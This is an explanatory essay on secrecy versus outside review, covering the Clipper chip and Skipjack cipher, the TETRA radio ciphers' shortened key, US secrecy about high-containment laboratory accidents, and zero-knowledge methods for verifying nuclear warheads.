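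Second, the panel concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key. The public had to trust the panel on this. The reviewers found that the cipher's output looked random, that two suspicious keys weren't weak, and that differential cryptanalysis didn't work. In that method, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. But much of the reviewers' confidence came from what the NSA had told them about its own work.

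Finally, they concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy. They had assumed throughout that the attacker knew the cipher, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. If they were right, publishing the cipher would have harmed the government's wiretaps but not callers.

### The flaw that Blaze found

The NSA unintentionally helped Blaze find the flaw. A group from the agency visited Bell Laboratories to answer questions about Clipper. Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters. He came home with samples of a plug-in computer card containing a newer version of the chip, and with permission to publish whatever he found.

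Blaze didn't know how Skipjack worked, what the family key was, or how the checksum was calculated, so he studied a question he could test from outside, whether the chip could force people to send a proper LEAF. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains why it can't. The receiving chip doesn't have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it can't tell whether either is genuine. It can check only the 16-bit checksum. A random 128-bit string has a 1 in 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) chance of passing that check, and a cheat can use his own chip to test random strings until one passes. The other chip then accepts the call, Skipjack encrypts it at full strength, and police who open the LEAF find nonsense.

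Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's card, so the search took

2<sup>16</sup> × 38 ms ≈ 42 minutes

on average. That is hopeless for a telephone call but tolerable for email, fax or stored files, and 60 cards working together would find a string in under 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-storage program that cheated in this way, and apart from the delay it behaved just like an honest one. He also found easier tricks for two people who both wanted to cheat. For example, the receiver's chip could make a LEAF of its own and load that, so that the sender never had to send one.

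None of this needed secret information. The size of the checksum was public, and Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with pointing out the possible weakness in an online discussion group in January 1994. Skipjack was kept secret to stop people using the cipher without the escrow. They could do so even while it was secret, though the secrecy forced them to get one of the government's chips first.

*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994) reposted the government's reply. NIST pointed out, correctly, that Blaze's methods didn't let anyone read a user's messages, and that criminals had simpler ways to avoid wiretaps, such as buying a different device. It also said that the designers had understood the attack from the beginning. Industry hadn't wanted a checksum, because an error on a bad line could then block a call, but had finally accepted one provided that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The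 session key took 80 of those and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

This defence is plausible, but it means the owner knew about a weakness in the containment measure before the public did. Brickell and colleagues hadn't mentioned it in their report. Blaze suggested reducing the weakness by leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF to make room for a 32-bit checksum. Police would need at most a few extra seconds to find the missing bits, while a cheat with one card would need about five years to forge a LEAF, instead of 42 minutes.

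### What the panel had looked for

The five reviewers knew that the cipher was only one part of the system. In July 1993 they listed the LEAF among the components that mattered, but they put off the wider assessment to a final report because the government was still designing parts of the escrow system. They were still working on the assessment nine months later. Denning told Congress in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (1994) that the panel had examined the secret method for creating the LEAF to make sure it didn't expose anyone's keys, and had "found no vulnerabilities."

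She was speaking on May 3, 1994, and Blaze had written his paper in April. The two findings are compatible, because the panel had asked whether an outsider could use the LEAF to steal a user's key, while Blaze asked whether a user could withhold his key from the police. Anyone reviewing the system for its users would naturally start with the panel's question. But a review of the containment measure had to start with Blaze's, because the government had added the LEAF only so that the police could get the key.

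The timing made this worse. Denning described the scheme to Congress as a government standard while she and her colleagues were still reviewing it, and Oldehoeft and Branstad called it "recently-approved" that June in their *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*. The government had published the favourable report on the cipher first and adopted the system before the review was finished. Someone who knew only that five respected experts had approved Clipper's cipher could easily have assumed that they had approved the whole system.

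Blaze later named Kent and Maher, two of the five, among the people whose comments had improved his paper. The scheme faded away over the next few years, though Blaze doubts that the flaw he found was the deciding cause. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves, and people had to pay for the chip when software was starting to do the same job almost for free.

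### What outsiders found in Skipjack

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, which allowed outsiders to check the panel's second conclusion. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, say that they wrote up their first observations on June 25, after several hours of work. By July 2, according to the list in Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, they had broken a version that lacked only three of the full cipher's 320 XORs, which are small operations that combine two strings of bits. A personal computer could find that version's key in a few seconds, given 500 messages of the attacker's choice. Nobody used that version, but the result showed how much the cipher's security depended on small details of its design.

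The best-known attack came soon afterwards. Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often measure a cipher's safety margin by how many rounds they can break. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, a longer version of a 1999 conference paper, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) found that if two messages differ in one particular way, then after 24 rounds their scrambled forms can never differ in another particular way. An attacker can therefore guess part of the key and use it to undo the outer rounds. If the result shows the impossible difference, the guess is wrong. The attacker repeats this with many pairs of messages until only the right key is left.

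This worked against 31 rounds, but it was barely faster than trying every key. The attack needs at least 2<sup>34</sup> chosen messages (about 17 billion), more than two million terabytes of memory and 2<sup>78</sup> steps, while trying every key takes at most 2<sup>80</sup>. Biham and colleagues explain that the method doesn't carry over directly to the full 32 rounds.

The panel's verdict on the cipher held up. Seven years after the cipher was published, the best attack in the survey by Biham and colleagues reached 31 of its 32 rounds and was barely faster than trying every key. The panel could not have been expected to find that attack, because nobody had published a general method for attacks of this kind at the time of the review. But a margin of one round is thin, and the panel had not told the public how large the margin was.

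The panel's correct verdict on Skipjack is weak evidence that its review was reliable. The NSA had apparently designed a good cipher, which a careless panel would have approved too. With the same five weeks and the same reliance on the NSA, the panel might have missed a subtle flaw. Public analysis also produces mistakes. A second group published attacks on shortened versions of Skipjack, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found errors in some of them, which he could do because he had the cipher. In 1993 nobody without a clearance could have repeated the panel's tests.

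### TETRA and its secret ciphers

TETRA stands for Terrestrial Trunked Radio, and "trunked" means that many users share a pool of channels. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995, according to the conference slides *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023). Most of the world's police forces use it. The same team's research paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), also lists prisons, armies, ambulance services, airports, ports, oil rigs, pipelines and electricity networks. TETRA is used in more than 120 countries, according to a joint statement by ETSI and an industry association (*ETSI & TCCA Provide Statement on TETRA Security Algorithms Research Findings Publication*, The Critical Communications Review, 2023).

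Most of the standard is public. The exceptions were the method radios and networks use to identify each other and four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, which encrypt the signal between a radio and its base station.

| Cipher | Intended users | What outsiders learned in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | General use worldwide, including infrastructure and some police and armies outside Europe | Its 80-bit key has an effective length of 32 bits |
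| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and armies in Europe | No comparable weakness |
| TEA3 | The same kinds of users outside Europe | An odd component, but no practical attack |
| TEA4 | General use, though hardly anyone adopted it | The researchers did not recover it |

A manufacturer that wanted the ciphers had to convince ETSI that it was a "bona fide" maker of TETRA equipment, sign a non-disclosure agreement and build in protection against reverse engineering. The rules for TEA2 were stricter and covered even the companies that repaired or destroyed the radios. Academics could not obtain the ciphers on terms that let them publish. Meijer and colleagues remark that these rules probably hindered scientists more than they hindered spies, who could steal the specification.

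In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that governments had strongly recommended secrecy because some of the ciphers concerned national security. When she pressed him, he said that ETSI could publish the ciphers anyway and that he didn't know why it didn't.

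### How the researchers got the ciphers, and what TEA1 did to its key

Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They chose a model that ran the ciphers as software because taking apart a chip is much slower. The radio kept them encrypted and decrypted them only inside a protected area of its processor. A programming error let the team run their own code on the radio. They then worked out the key from tiny differences in how long the decryption took, and decrypted the ciphers. The radio's internal software for three of the four ciphers was already circulating online.

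The researchers announced five vulnerabilities on July 24, 2023 and released the technical details on August 9, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023). They considered two critical, including the shortened key in TEA1.

ETSI advertised TEA1 as having an 80-bit key, the same length as Skipjack's. Users loaded 80 bits, but the cipher reduced them to 32 before encrypting anything. This cut the number of keys an attacker had to try from 2<sup>80</sup> to 2<sup>32</sup>, a factor of about 281 trillion. Zetter reports that the researchers could find the key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. The following table shows how long the same computer would need for longer keys, assuming that 32 bits take one minute.

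| Effective key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (TEA1 in reality) | 4.3 billion | 1 minute |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 thousand trillion | 32 years |
| 80 bits (TEA1 as advertised, Skipjack) | 1.2 trillion trillion | 535 million years |

Meijer and colleagues call the weakening deliberate, and so evident that anyone who knew the cipher could intercept TEA1 traffic with very few resources. TEA1's protection therefore depended almost entirely on attackers not knowing the design, the opposite of what the panel had said about Skipjack. Most of the companies that installed the radios and the people who used them had not seen the design, but Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably had. If so, this was the worst case in Anderson's model, in which the attackers have the design and the outside testers don't.

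The other critical flaw was in the public part of the standard. As RTL-SDR's *Encryption on the TETRA Protocol has been broken* explains, TETRA's encryption depends on the network's clock, and an attacker can fake the time the network broadcasts. With a false base station, he can use this to decrypt messages, whichever of the ciphers they use. Meijer and colleagues say that outsiders could have found one of the most severe problems without seeing the secret ciphers, and they suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from looking. That is a guess, but it would explain why such a flaw went unreported for so long in a widely used standard.

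### ETSI's defence

ETSI objected to the word "backdoor". Murgatroyd said that TEA1 had been designed in the early 1990s to meet export controls, and that a cipher with 80 effective bits would not have been exportable. His TETRA committee would have preferred the strongest possible key. A separate ETSI group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, had designed the cipher, and the committee learned of the reduction only when it received the finished software.

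The researchers and ETSI agree that the designers shortened the key on purpose and that the public description left this out. Export controls explain why the key was short, but not why ETSI let people believe it was long. Zetter suggested that ETSI could have kept the cipher private and still told users its real strength. Murgatroyd answered that the ciphers were private and that customers had to make sure their own systems were secure enough, but he conceded that this was difficult with a private algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers had known about the reduction and could have told their customers how to protect themselves.

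Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits would probably have been enough 25 years earlier, but figures from the Skipjack review suggest otherwise. In 1993, one processor of a Cray supercomputer could carry out about 89,000 Skipjack encryptions a second. If TEA1 ran at a similar speed, that processor could have tried all 4.3 billion keys in about 13 hours. The machine would have been too expensive for a criminal but not for a government.

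His best point was that people who need high security shouldn't rely on one layer. He said British users of the stronger TEA2 always add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to the other. He also knew of no actual attacks on TETRA, though he accepted Zetter's reply that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce one.

Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers whether the odd component in TEA3 was a weakness, and they said it wasn't, without going into detail. Zetter asked Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, who had examined the component with his team. He said it was very poorly done and would badly break many ciphers, but they couldn't see a way to exploit it in TEA3. The private and public reviews agree, but Leander's is more useful to an outsider because he gave his reasoning and other people can check it.

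### Publication, and another short key in 2025

ETSI had already written three replacement ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and at first planned to keep them secret too. Zetter reported in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* that ETSI asked its members to reconsider after a public backlash. After the members voted for openness, ETSI agreed to release all seven ciphers and the specifications for managing keys, according to Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. In its November 14 statement, ETSI (2023) said that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s and that governments now protect their own networks with public ciphers. Murgatroyd invited academics to review the published ciphers.

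In August 2025, Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, drew attention to the same three researchers' new findings on end-to-end encryption for TETRA radios, the extra layer that users of TEA1 were supposed to add. At least one version cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits. That is far better than 32 bits, but it is the length of the DES key, which the Skipjack panel had treated as the standard to beat in 1993. ETSI's decision to publish seven ciphers had not opened the end-to-end layer to review, because the layer was not among them.

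### Who could have told the users

Outsiders had seen the secret design in both cases, including the five Skipjack reviewers and every manufacturer that signed ETSI's agreement. The main difference was that the reviewers had agreed in advance to report publicly, while the manufacturers had agreed to keep quiet and also had a commercial interest in selling radios. Anyone with the reviewers' level of access would probably have noticed within half a day that TEA1 discarded 48 of its 80 key bits, since the reduction is plain from reading the cipher. One public sentence giving the effective key length would have been enough to warn a pipeline company, without revealing how the cipher worked.

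However, the government might not have let a cleared panel publish that sentence. Skipjack's reviewers had good news, which the NSA had good reason to want published. Nobody knows what would have happened to a report that the cipher was weak. The NSA's treatment of Blaze is somewhat reassuring, because it gave him the card, let him publish and, by his account, took the result with good humour. But Blaze was not a cleared reviewer. He had one piece of hardware and no secrets to protect, was free to choose his own question, and found what the panel hadn't reported.

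The harm from each flaw depended on how late it was found. Blaze published about a year after the White House announced Clipper, when AT&T was the only company making a full product with the chip and his own card was a prototype. Within weeks, NIST said that the NSA had added protection to the production cards. TETRA's ciphers had been in service for more than two decades, in millions of devices, when Midnight Blue told ETSI about the flaws in early 2022. ETSI issued a revised standard that October and made the new ciphers available the following March. When Zetter asked Murgatroyd in 2023 whether customers already using the old ciphers were protected, he said they were not.

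## High-containment laboratories and the law that closed their records

The designers of Skipjack and TETRA kept their ciphers secret. By contrast, the US government publishes an official manual on the engineering of laboratories that handle lethal pathogens, but withholds much of what happens at any particular laboratory, including accidents.

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes four biosafety levels, each a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building features. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, summarised the manual in its testimony *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007). Level 3 (BSL-3) is for agents that can spread through the air and cause serious or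 fatal disease, such as anthrax and avian flu. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola, for which there is no vaccine or treatment. An important protection at BSL-4 is negative air pressure, which makes air leak into the laboratory instead of out.

The manual describes how a laboratory should work, but it doesn't show whether a particular laboratory works that way. In June 2007, lightning struck around the CDC's newest BSL-4 building in Atlanta. The main and backup power both failed for an hour, and the building lost its negative pressure. Builders on the next site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody at the CDC had noticed. The building did not yet hold any live pathogens. Two months later, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near the British laboratories at Pirbright, where investigators found cracked drains with tree roots growing into them.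 They suspected that contaminated water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the mud away.

### What the 2002 law closed

Congress began regulating dangerous pathogens in 1996, the year after Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria, according to the timeline in Edwin's *Balancing Security and Transparency for BSAT Research*. The 1996 law covered only transfers between laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax sent through the mail infected 22 people and killed five. At a 2007 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets* (2008), Representative Joe Barton said Congress had been astonished to learn after the attacks that the government didn't know how many American laboratories handled anthrax.

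The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 therefore made every holder of a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official list, register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture (USDA). This gave the government a national database of who held what and where. A terrorist looking for anthrax would have liked a copy, and anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). So Congress added an exemption, now in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. It forbids federal agencies to release the following under FOIA:

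- registration and transfer documents, and information from them that identifies a holder, its location or its agents
- the national database
- the security measures at a specific site
- "any notification of a release of a listed agent or toxin", and any notice of theft or loss
- the parts of an inspection report that identify a holder or its agents, if the agency finds that disclosure "would endanger public health or safety"

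The condition on inspection reports doesn't apply to accident notices, so an agency must withhold a notice of a release even if it thinks publication would be harmless. The law sets no date when the notice becomes public. Congress also backdated the exemption to the start of the 1996 law (U.S. Congress, 2002).

But agencies can't use the exemption to withhold anything from Congress, and it doesn't change the ordinary rules on statistics or general security policies. It also binds only federal agencies. If a state university reports an accident to the CDC, the CDC must refuse to release the report under FOIA, but the university's own copy may still be open under state law.

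### The infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an aerosol. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a flu-like disease that can spread to the nervous system or the lining of the heart. She was experienced with tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in, and she wore what she would have worn for that work, a respirator and loose protective glasses. Investigators later concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes while she was cleaning the aerosol chamber. She was not authorised to work with *Brucella*, and the university was not authorised to aerosolise it.

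CDC inspectors arrived for a routine visit 13 days later. They recorded 47 departures from the rules but none of the violations discovered later. They could hardly have found the infection, since the researcher didn't yet feel ill. Her doctor at first thought she had flu, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis only on April 16. She told the university, which was legally required to tell the CDC but didn't. In November 2006 GAO staff visited the campus and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the case were present, and none mentioned it.

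The infection became public because of the Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin that collected laboratory safety records. According to GAO, the group found the case by chance in unrelated documents and then demanded the records. Its director, Edward Hammond, told Congress that the university answered a request for its accident records with a single page (Hammond 2007, *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*). After several months of letters and the involvement of the district attorney, the total reached about 3,000 pages.

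Hammond says he used the Texas Public Information Act, although GAO and CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) both say it was the federal FOIA. Hammond's version is more plausible because FOIA doesn't cover state universities, and the CDC couldn't have released a report it had never received.

The university notified the CDC about a year after the infection. On April 20, 2007, the CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work and all its aerosol experiments with select agents. On June 30 it extended the order to all select agent work on campus, the first time it had suspended such work at an entire institution. CIDRAP News reports that 18 investigators came in July. They found that three vials were missing and that people without approval had had access to select agents at least seven times. Blood tests also suggested that several workers had been exposed to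 the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university hadn't reported either. Its officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. They also said that none of the incidents had threatened anyone outside the laboratory.

In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). It was the largest fine of its kind. Officials had counted over a dozen violations, each carrying a fine of up to $500,000, so the maximum was above $6 million. The university's president said she had proposed the sum to restart the research sooner. Hammond thought the publicity had hurt the university more than the fine.

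Federal secrecy continued after newspapers had reported all this. The CDC told Hammond that it would neither confirm nor deny that the investigators' report existed, although the report was already on the *Dallas Morning News* website. The official list of penalties, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Select Agents and Toxins*, identifies the payer of the $1 million as "A Texas University".

Other laboratories had accidents too, many of which Hammond found in the minutes of local safety committees. At the University of North Carolina, for example, an exhaust fan failed in a BSL-3 laboratory and exposed workers to tuberculosis. Someone had switched off the alarm that should have warned them, and the US Army had inspected and approved the laboratory a month earlier. Hammond was an advocate, but he acknowledged that his examples came mostly from institutions that were more open about their accidents.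 Those that kept no minutes, or refused to release them, may have been worse.

### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 a CDC scientist in Atlanta failed to sterilise plates of anthrax bacteria prepared by a new method and passed them to a laboratory with weaker protections, which may have exposed staff to live spores (GAO, 2014). A second lapse involved cross-contamination with H5N1 bird flu. On July 11 the CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous materials (Safety+Health, *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*). The agency's director, Tom Frieden, told a House subcommittee that the anthrax case pointed to "needed improvements in our oversight systems" (ASIS International, *Lax Lab Safety*, 2014).

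GAO told Congress in 2007 that oversight of these laboratories was fragmented and relied on self-policing, and it repeated that description in July 2014. *High-Containment Laboratories* (Kingsbury, 2014) presented the subcommittee with GAO's findings and its case for national standards on how to build and run such laboratories.

Alison Young of *USA Today* obtained government reports of more than 1,100 laboratory incidents from 2008 to 2012, according to barfblog's *Hundreds of U.S. bioterror lab mishaps cloaked in secrecy*. In more than half of the incidents, workers needed medical evaluation or treatment. Investigators confirmed infection or illness in five, and all the workers recovered.

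USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted 83 reports from February 2003 to December 2006, or about 21 a year, compared with about 220 a year from Young's figure. It seems likely that laboratories were reporting only a fraction of their accidents in the earlier period. The two counts may define an incident differently, and the number of laboratories was growing, but accidents probably didn't become ten times as common so quickly. Hammond saw signs of underreporting in 2007, when two other Texas universities sent him accident reports that all dated from after the Texas A&M story broke. Both said they had no earlier records of any incident.

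Young's later stories were about the CDC's own laboratories. Regulators had secretly taken enforcement action against them six times for "serious or repeated violations", according to The Washington Times (2016). The CDC took nearly two years to release the incident reports she requested. Society of Environmental Journalists' *CDC Keeps Secret Its Mishaps With Deadly Germs* (2017) reproduces part of her account. The CDC had blacked out the names of the pathogens and often the whole description of what went wrong, but so inconsistently that a word hidden in one email was sometimes legible in the next. In one reported incident, a scientist's air hose had "again" disconnected from the protective suit in a BSL-4 laboratory.

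GAO (2016) also noted that the CDC, the Defense Department and the Army had planned fixes for their laboratories' problems but had not set all the deadlines. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* examined shipments of pathogens that the senders wrongly believed were dead, and found that regulators had no consistent written criteria for handling such incidents. A later report covered the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the CDC and USDA jointly regulate 276 laboratories, and concluded that the programme "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight" (quoted in The Scientist). The CDC and USDA own many of the laboratories they regulate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider a fully independent body. According to The Express Tribune, GAO also thought the programme concentrated too much on preventing theft and too little on preventing accidents, a bias shared by the 2002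 exemption.

### What would help a thief?

Officials defended the secrecy by citing security and the 2002 law, according to a *USA Today* story reposted by SOFREP. The legal half of this defence is fairly strong. The law leaves an agency no choice about accident notices, and naming a suspended laboratory reveals that it is a registered one. The security half depends on the fact in question:

| Withheld fact | Value to a thief | Value to the public |
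|---|---|---|
| Room numbers, alarms, guards | High | Low |
| Which agents a site holds | Some, unless the site's research is already well known | Neighbours and local doctors would know what to prepare for |
| That vials are missing | Low, though it hints at weak controls | Shows whether the laboratory keeps track of its stock |
| How an accident happened | Usually very low | Shows whether the containment works |
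| The name of a suspended laboratory | Some, if the fault was in its security and remains unrepaired | Shows who performs badly |

Hammond came to a similar view after filing more than 1,000 requests for such records. He said that removing room numbers and details of security systems satisfied most laboratories' concerns, and that many records contained neither. He never asked for anything that would help someone steal a pathogen.

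The case for secrecy is weakest for the CDC's own laboratories. The CDC was already known to hold dangerous pathogens, and GAO had stated publicly that the agency's Atlanta laboratories were the only ones in the country handling smallpox. Disclosing that regulators had imposed sanctions on them would not have shown a thief a new target. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, told *USA Today* that there was "no security rationale" for withholding the names of suspended laboratories. His claim seems right for the CDC, though it is too broad to cover a little-known laboratory with a broken lock.

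Some accident records would help an attacker. GAO's report on the 2007 power failure revealed that one damaged cable could contribute to the loss of both power supplies in a BSL-4 building, and that the backup generators were in a shared plant elsewhere on the campus. GAO still published it within four months, before the full backup system was ready, though also before the laboratory was fully operational. A law could delay publication in such cases until the owner had made repairs.

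A better argument for confidentiality than the risk of theft is that publishing every accident report might lead to fewer reports. GAO noted that institutions may avoid reporting accidents because they fear bad publicity and the loss of research money. Experts told GAO that some personal anonymity would encourage people to come forward, and GAO cited aviation, where investigators analyse mistakes without attributing them to individuals.

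But a report can name the laboratory without naming the worker, and the Texas A&M case is evidence against the stronger version of the argument. The law already required the CDC to keep accident notices secret, and the university still didn't send one. It may have worried that its own copy would become public under Texas law. But it was also hiding the infection from a regulator that could shut it down, and keeping the notice from the public wouldn't have removed that motive.

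### The figures the programme publishes

Although the 2002 exemption did not cover statistics, the programme did not release its first public annual report until June 2016, as announced in CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). The reports give national totals, including the number and types of registered laboratories, the most commonly held agents, and the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories reported.

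The Federal Select Agent Program counted 196 inspections for 2024: 119 by the CDC, 24 by the USDA's inspection service, and 53 by the two together. It concluded that registered laboratories were compliant overall and that none of the year's "small number of reported incidents" had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Readers have to rely on the programme's own assessment, which may well be correct, but its two parent agencies run some of the registered laboratories. The USDA issued a revised list of agents in December 2024, which may make later totals harder to compare with earlier ones.

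Incident totals do not show which laboratories had the incidents, which is what neighbours would most want to know. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2017), there were 177 incidents in 2016 in which nearly 1,000 workers may have been exposed. These could have been spread across the country or concentrated in a few badly run laboratories. Regulators suspended four laboratories and ordered five more into a programme of corrections, but did not name any of them. The United Kingdom posts its enforcement actions and prosecutions online, so people there can at least check whether regulators have acted against a laboratory near them.

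## Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Edward Hammond's answer for laboratory records was to remove the room numbers and alarm details and release the rest. This is much harder with a nuclear warhead, because a measurement detailed enough to show that the warhead is real usually also reveals something about its design. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and forbids those countries from seeking such help. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons therefore has a legal duty not to learn the design.

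Treaties between the United States and Russia largely avoided the problem of checking a warhead without seeing inside it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain that inspectors could rely on missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or require countries to dismantle warheads. The host, the country that owns the warheads, could then offer a fake for dismantling and hide the real one. The inspector would have to tell the two apart without looking inside.

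### Information barriers

The older solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, a processor compares it with agreed values, and the inspector sees a green or red light. The device then deletes the measurement.

Each side has a different reason to distrust this device. The host must check that it doesn't leak the measurement, a step Glaser and colleagues call certification. The inspector must check that nobody has rigged it to show green for scrap, a step they call authentication. Each check makes the other harder. If the host guards the device between inspections, the inspector can't hide a transmitter in it, but the host has time to tamper with it. If the inspector takes it away to examine it, the host must worry about what remains in its memory.

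The two sides must also agree on what the device should measure. One option is a short list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The host then knows which fakes will pass. If the threshold is two kilograms, for example, the host can remove any plutonium above that amount and the warhead will still pass. The other option is to compare the whole radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead, or template. This is harder to fool, but somebody has to establish that the reference is real.

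Britain and Norway began building and testing an information barrier together in 2007. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), this was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together on this kind of research. They swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British inspectors played "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

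The barrier showed green all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole dismantling process. However, Norway and the United Kingdom concede that none of their measures could confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb, which they call the initialization problem. Torland had also supplied the equipment in the secure area and its staff took the measurements, while the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. The joint design gave some protection because both countries knew how the barrier was supposed to work. The barrier was also modular, so inspectors could take parts away to check them. After an inspection, though, they could not examine the module that processed the data, which was probably the one they would most want to see.

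The host's precautions had gaps too. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave some of them a chance to take measurements unsupervised. Both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the two governments call "obvious weaknesses". The teams had grown friendlier as they worked, and people who get along may feel more certain than their evidence justifies. A separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 showed that such confidence could also be easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

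When Britain played the host at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, the organisers told the hosts to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the hosts had built the warhead container. They therefore couldn't judge whether the host might deceive the detector, and they left with an incomplete understanding of the site. An inspector using an information barrier doesn't need to see the warhead, but still needs to know a good deal about its surroundings.

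In autumn 2012 the team tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and by 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool and said that using it in real inspections would be difficult.

### A proof with marbles

Another way to protect secret information is to avoid measuring it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace such proofs to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to physical inspection in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

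Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the method through a game. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing the number. Suppose each holds 30. She privately puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob then decides which cup she must empty into which bucket, and he counts 100 marbles in each. He already knew that an honest Alice would produce two totals of 100, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles were in each cup.

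Now suppose the second cup is a fake with only 20 marbles. If she put 70 marbles in each bucket, one total would be 90 and Bob would catch her. Her best plan is to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other, and hope that Bob matches the fake cup with the bucket of 80.

| Bob's choice | Real cup | Fake cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing Alice hoped for | 30 + 70 = 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 | She gets away with it |
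| The other pairing | 30 + 80 = 110 | 20 + 70 = 90 | Bob catches her |

Bob chooses at random after Alice has filled the buckets, so if she cheats, she has a 50% chance of going undetected. If they repeat the game with fresh buckets each time, her chance of going undetected in every round falls to 25% after two rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

Alice also risks her secret by cheating. From the totals of 110 and 90, Bob can tell that the cups differ by 10. If the fake cup had been empty, she would have needed a bucket of 100, and the wrong pairing would have produced 130 and 70. If Bob guessed that the fake was empty, he could work out that the real cup held 30. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that this was a "nice twist", because it gives the host a reason to be honest.

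### The same game with neutrons

In the warhead version, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The detectors are glass tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets, with no electronics that anyone could tamper with. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so a second exposure adds to the first.

The inspector places an object between a neutron source and a row of these detectors. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts form a rough picture of its inside, which the host must keep secret. The host therefore preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count, meaning the number of bubbles that will bring the total to an agreed maximum. With a maximum of 1,200, the numbers might look like this:

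| Detector position | Preloaded bubbles | Bubbles added during the inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Behind a thin part | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
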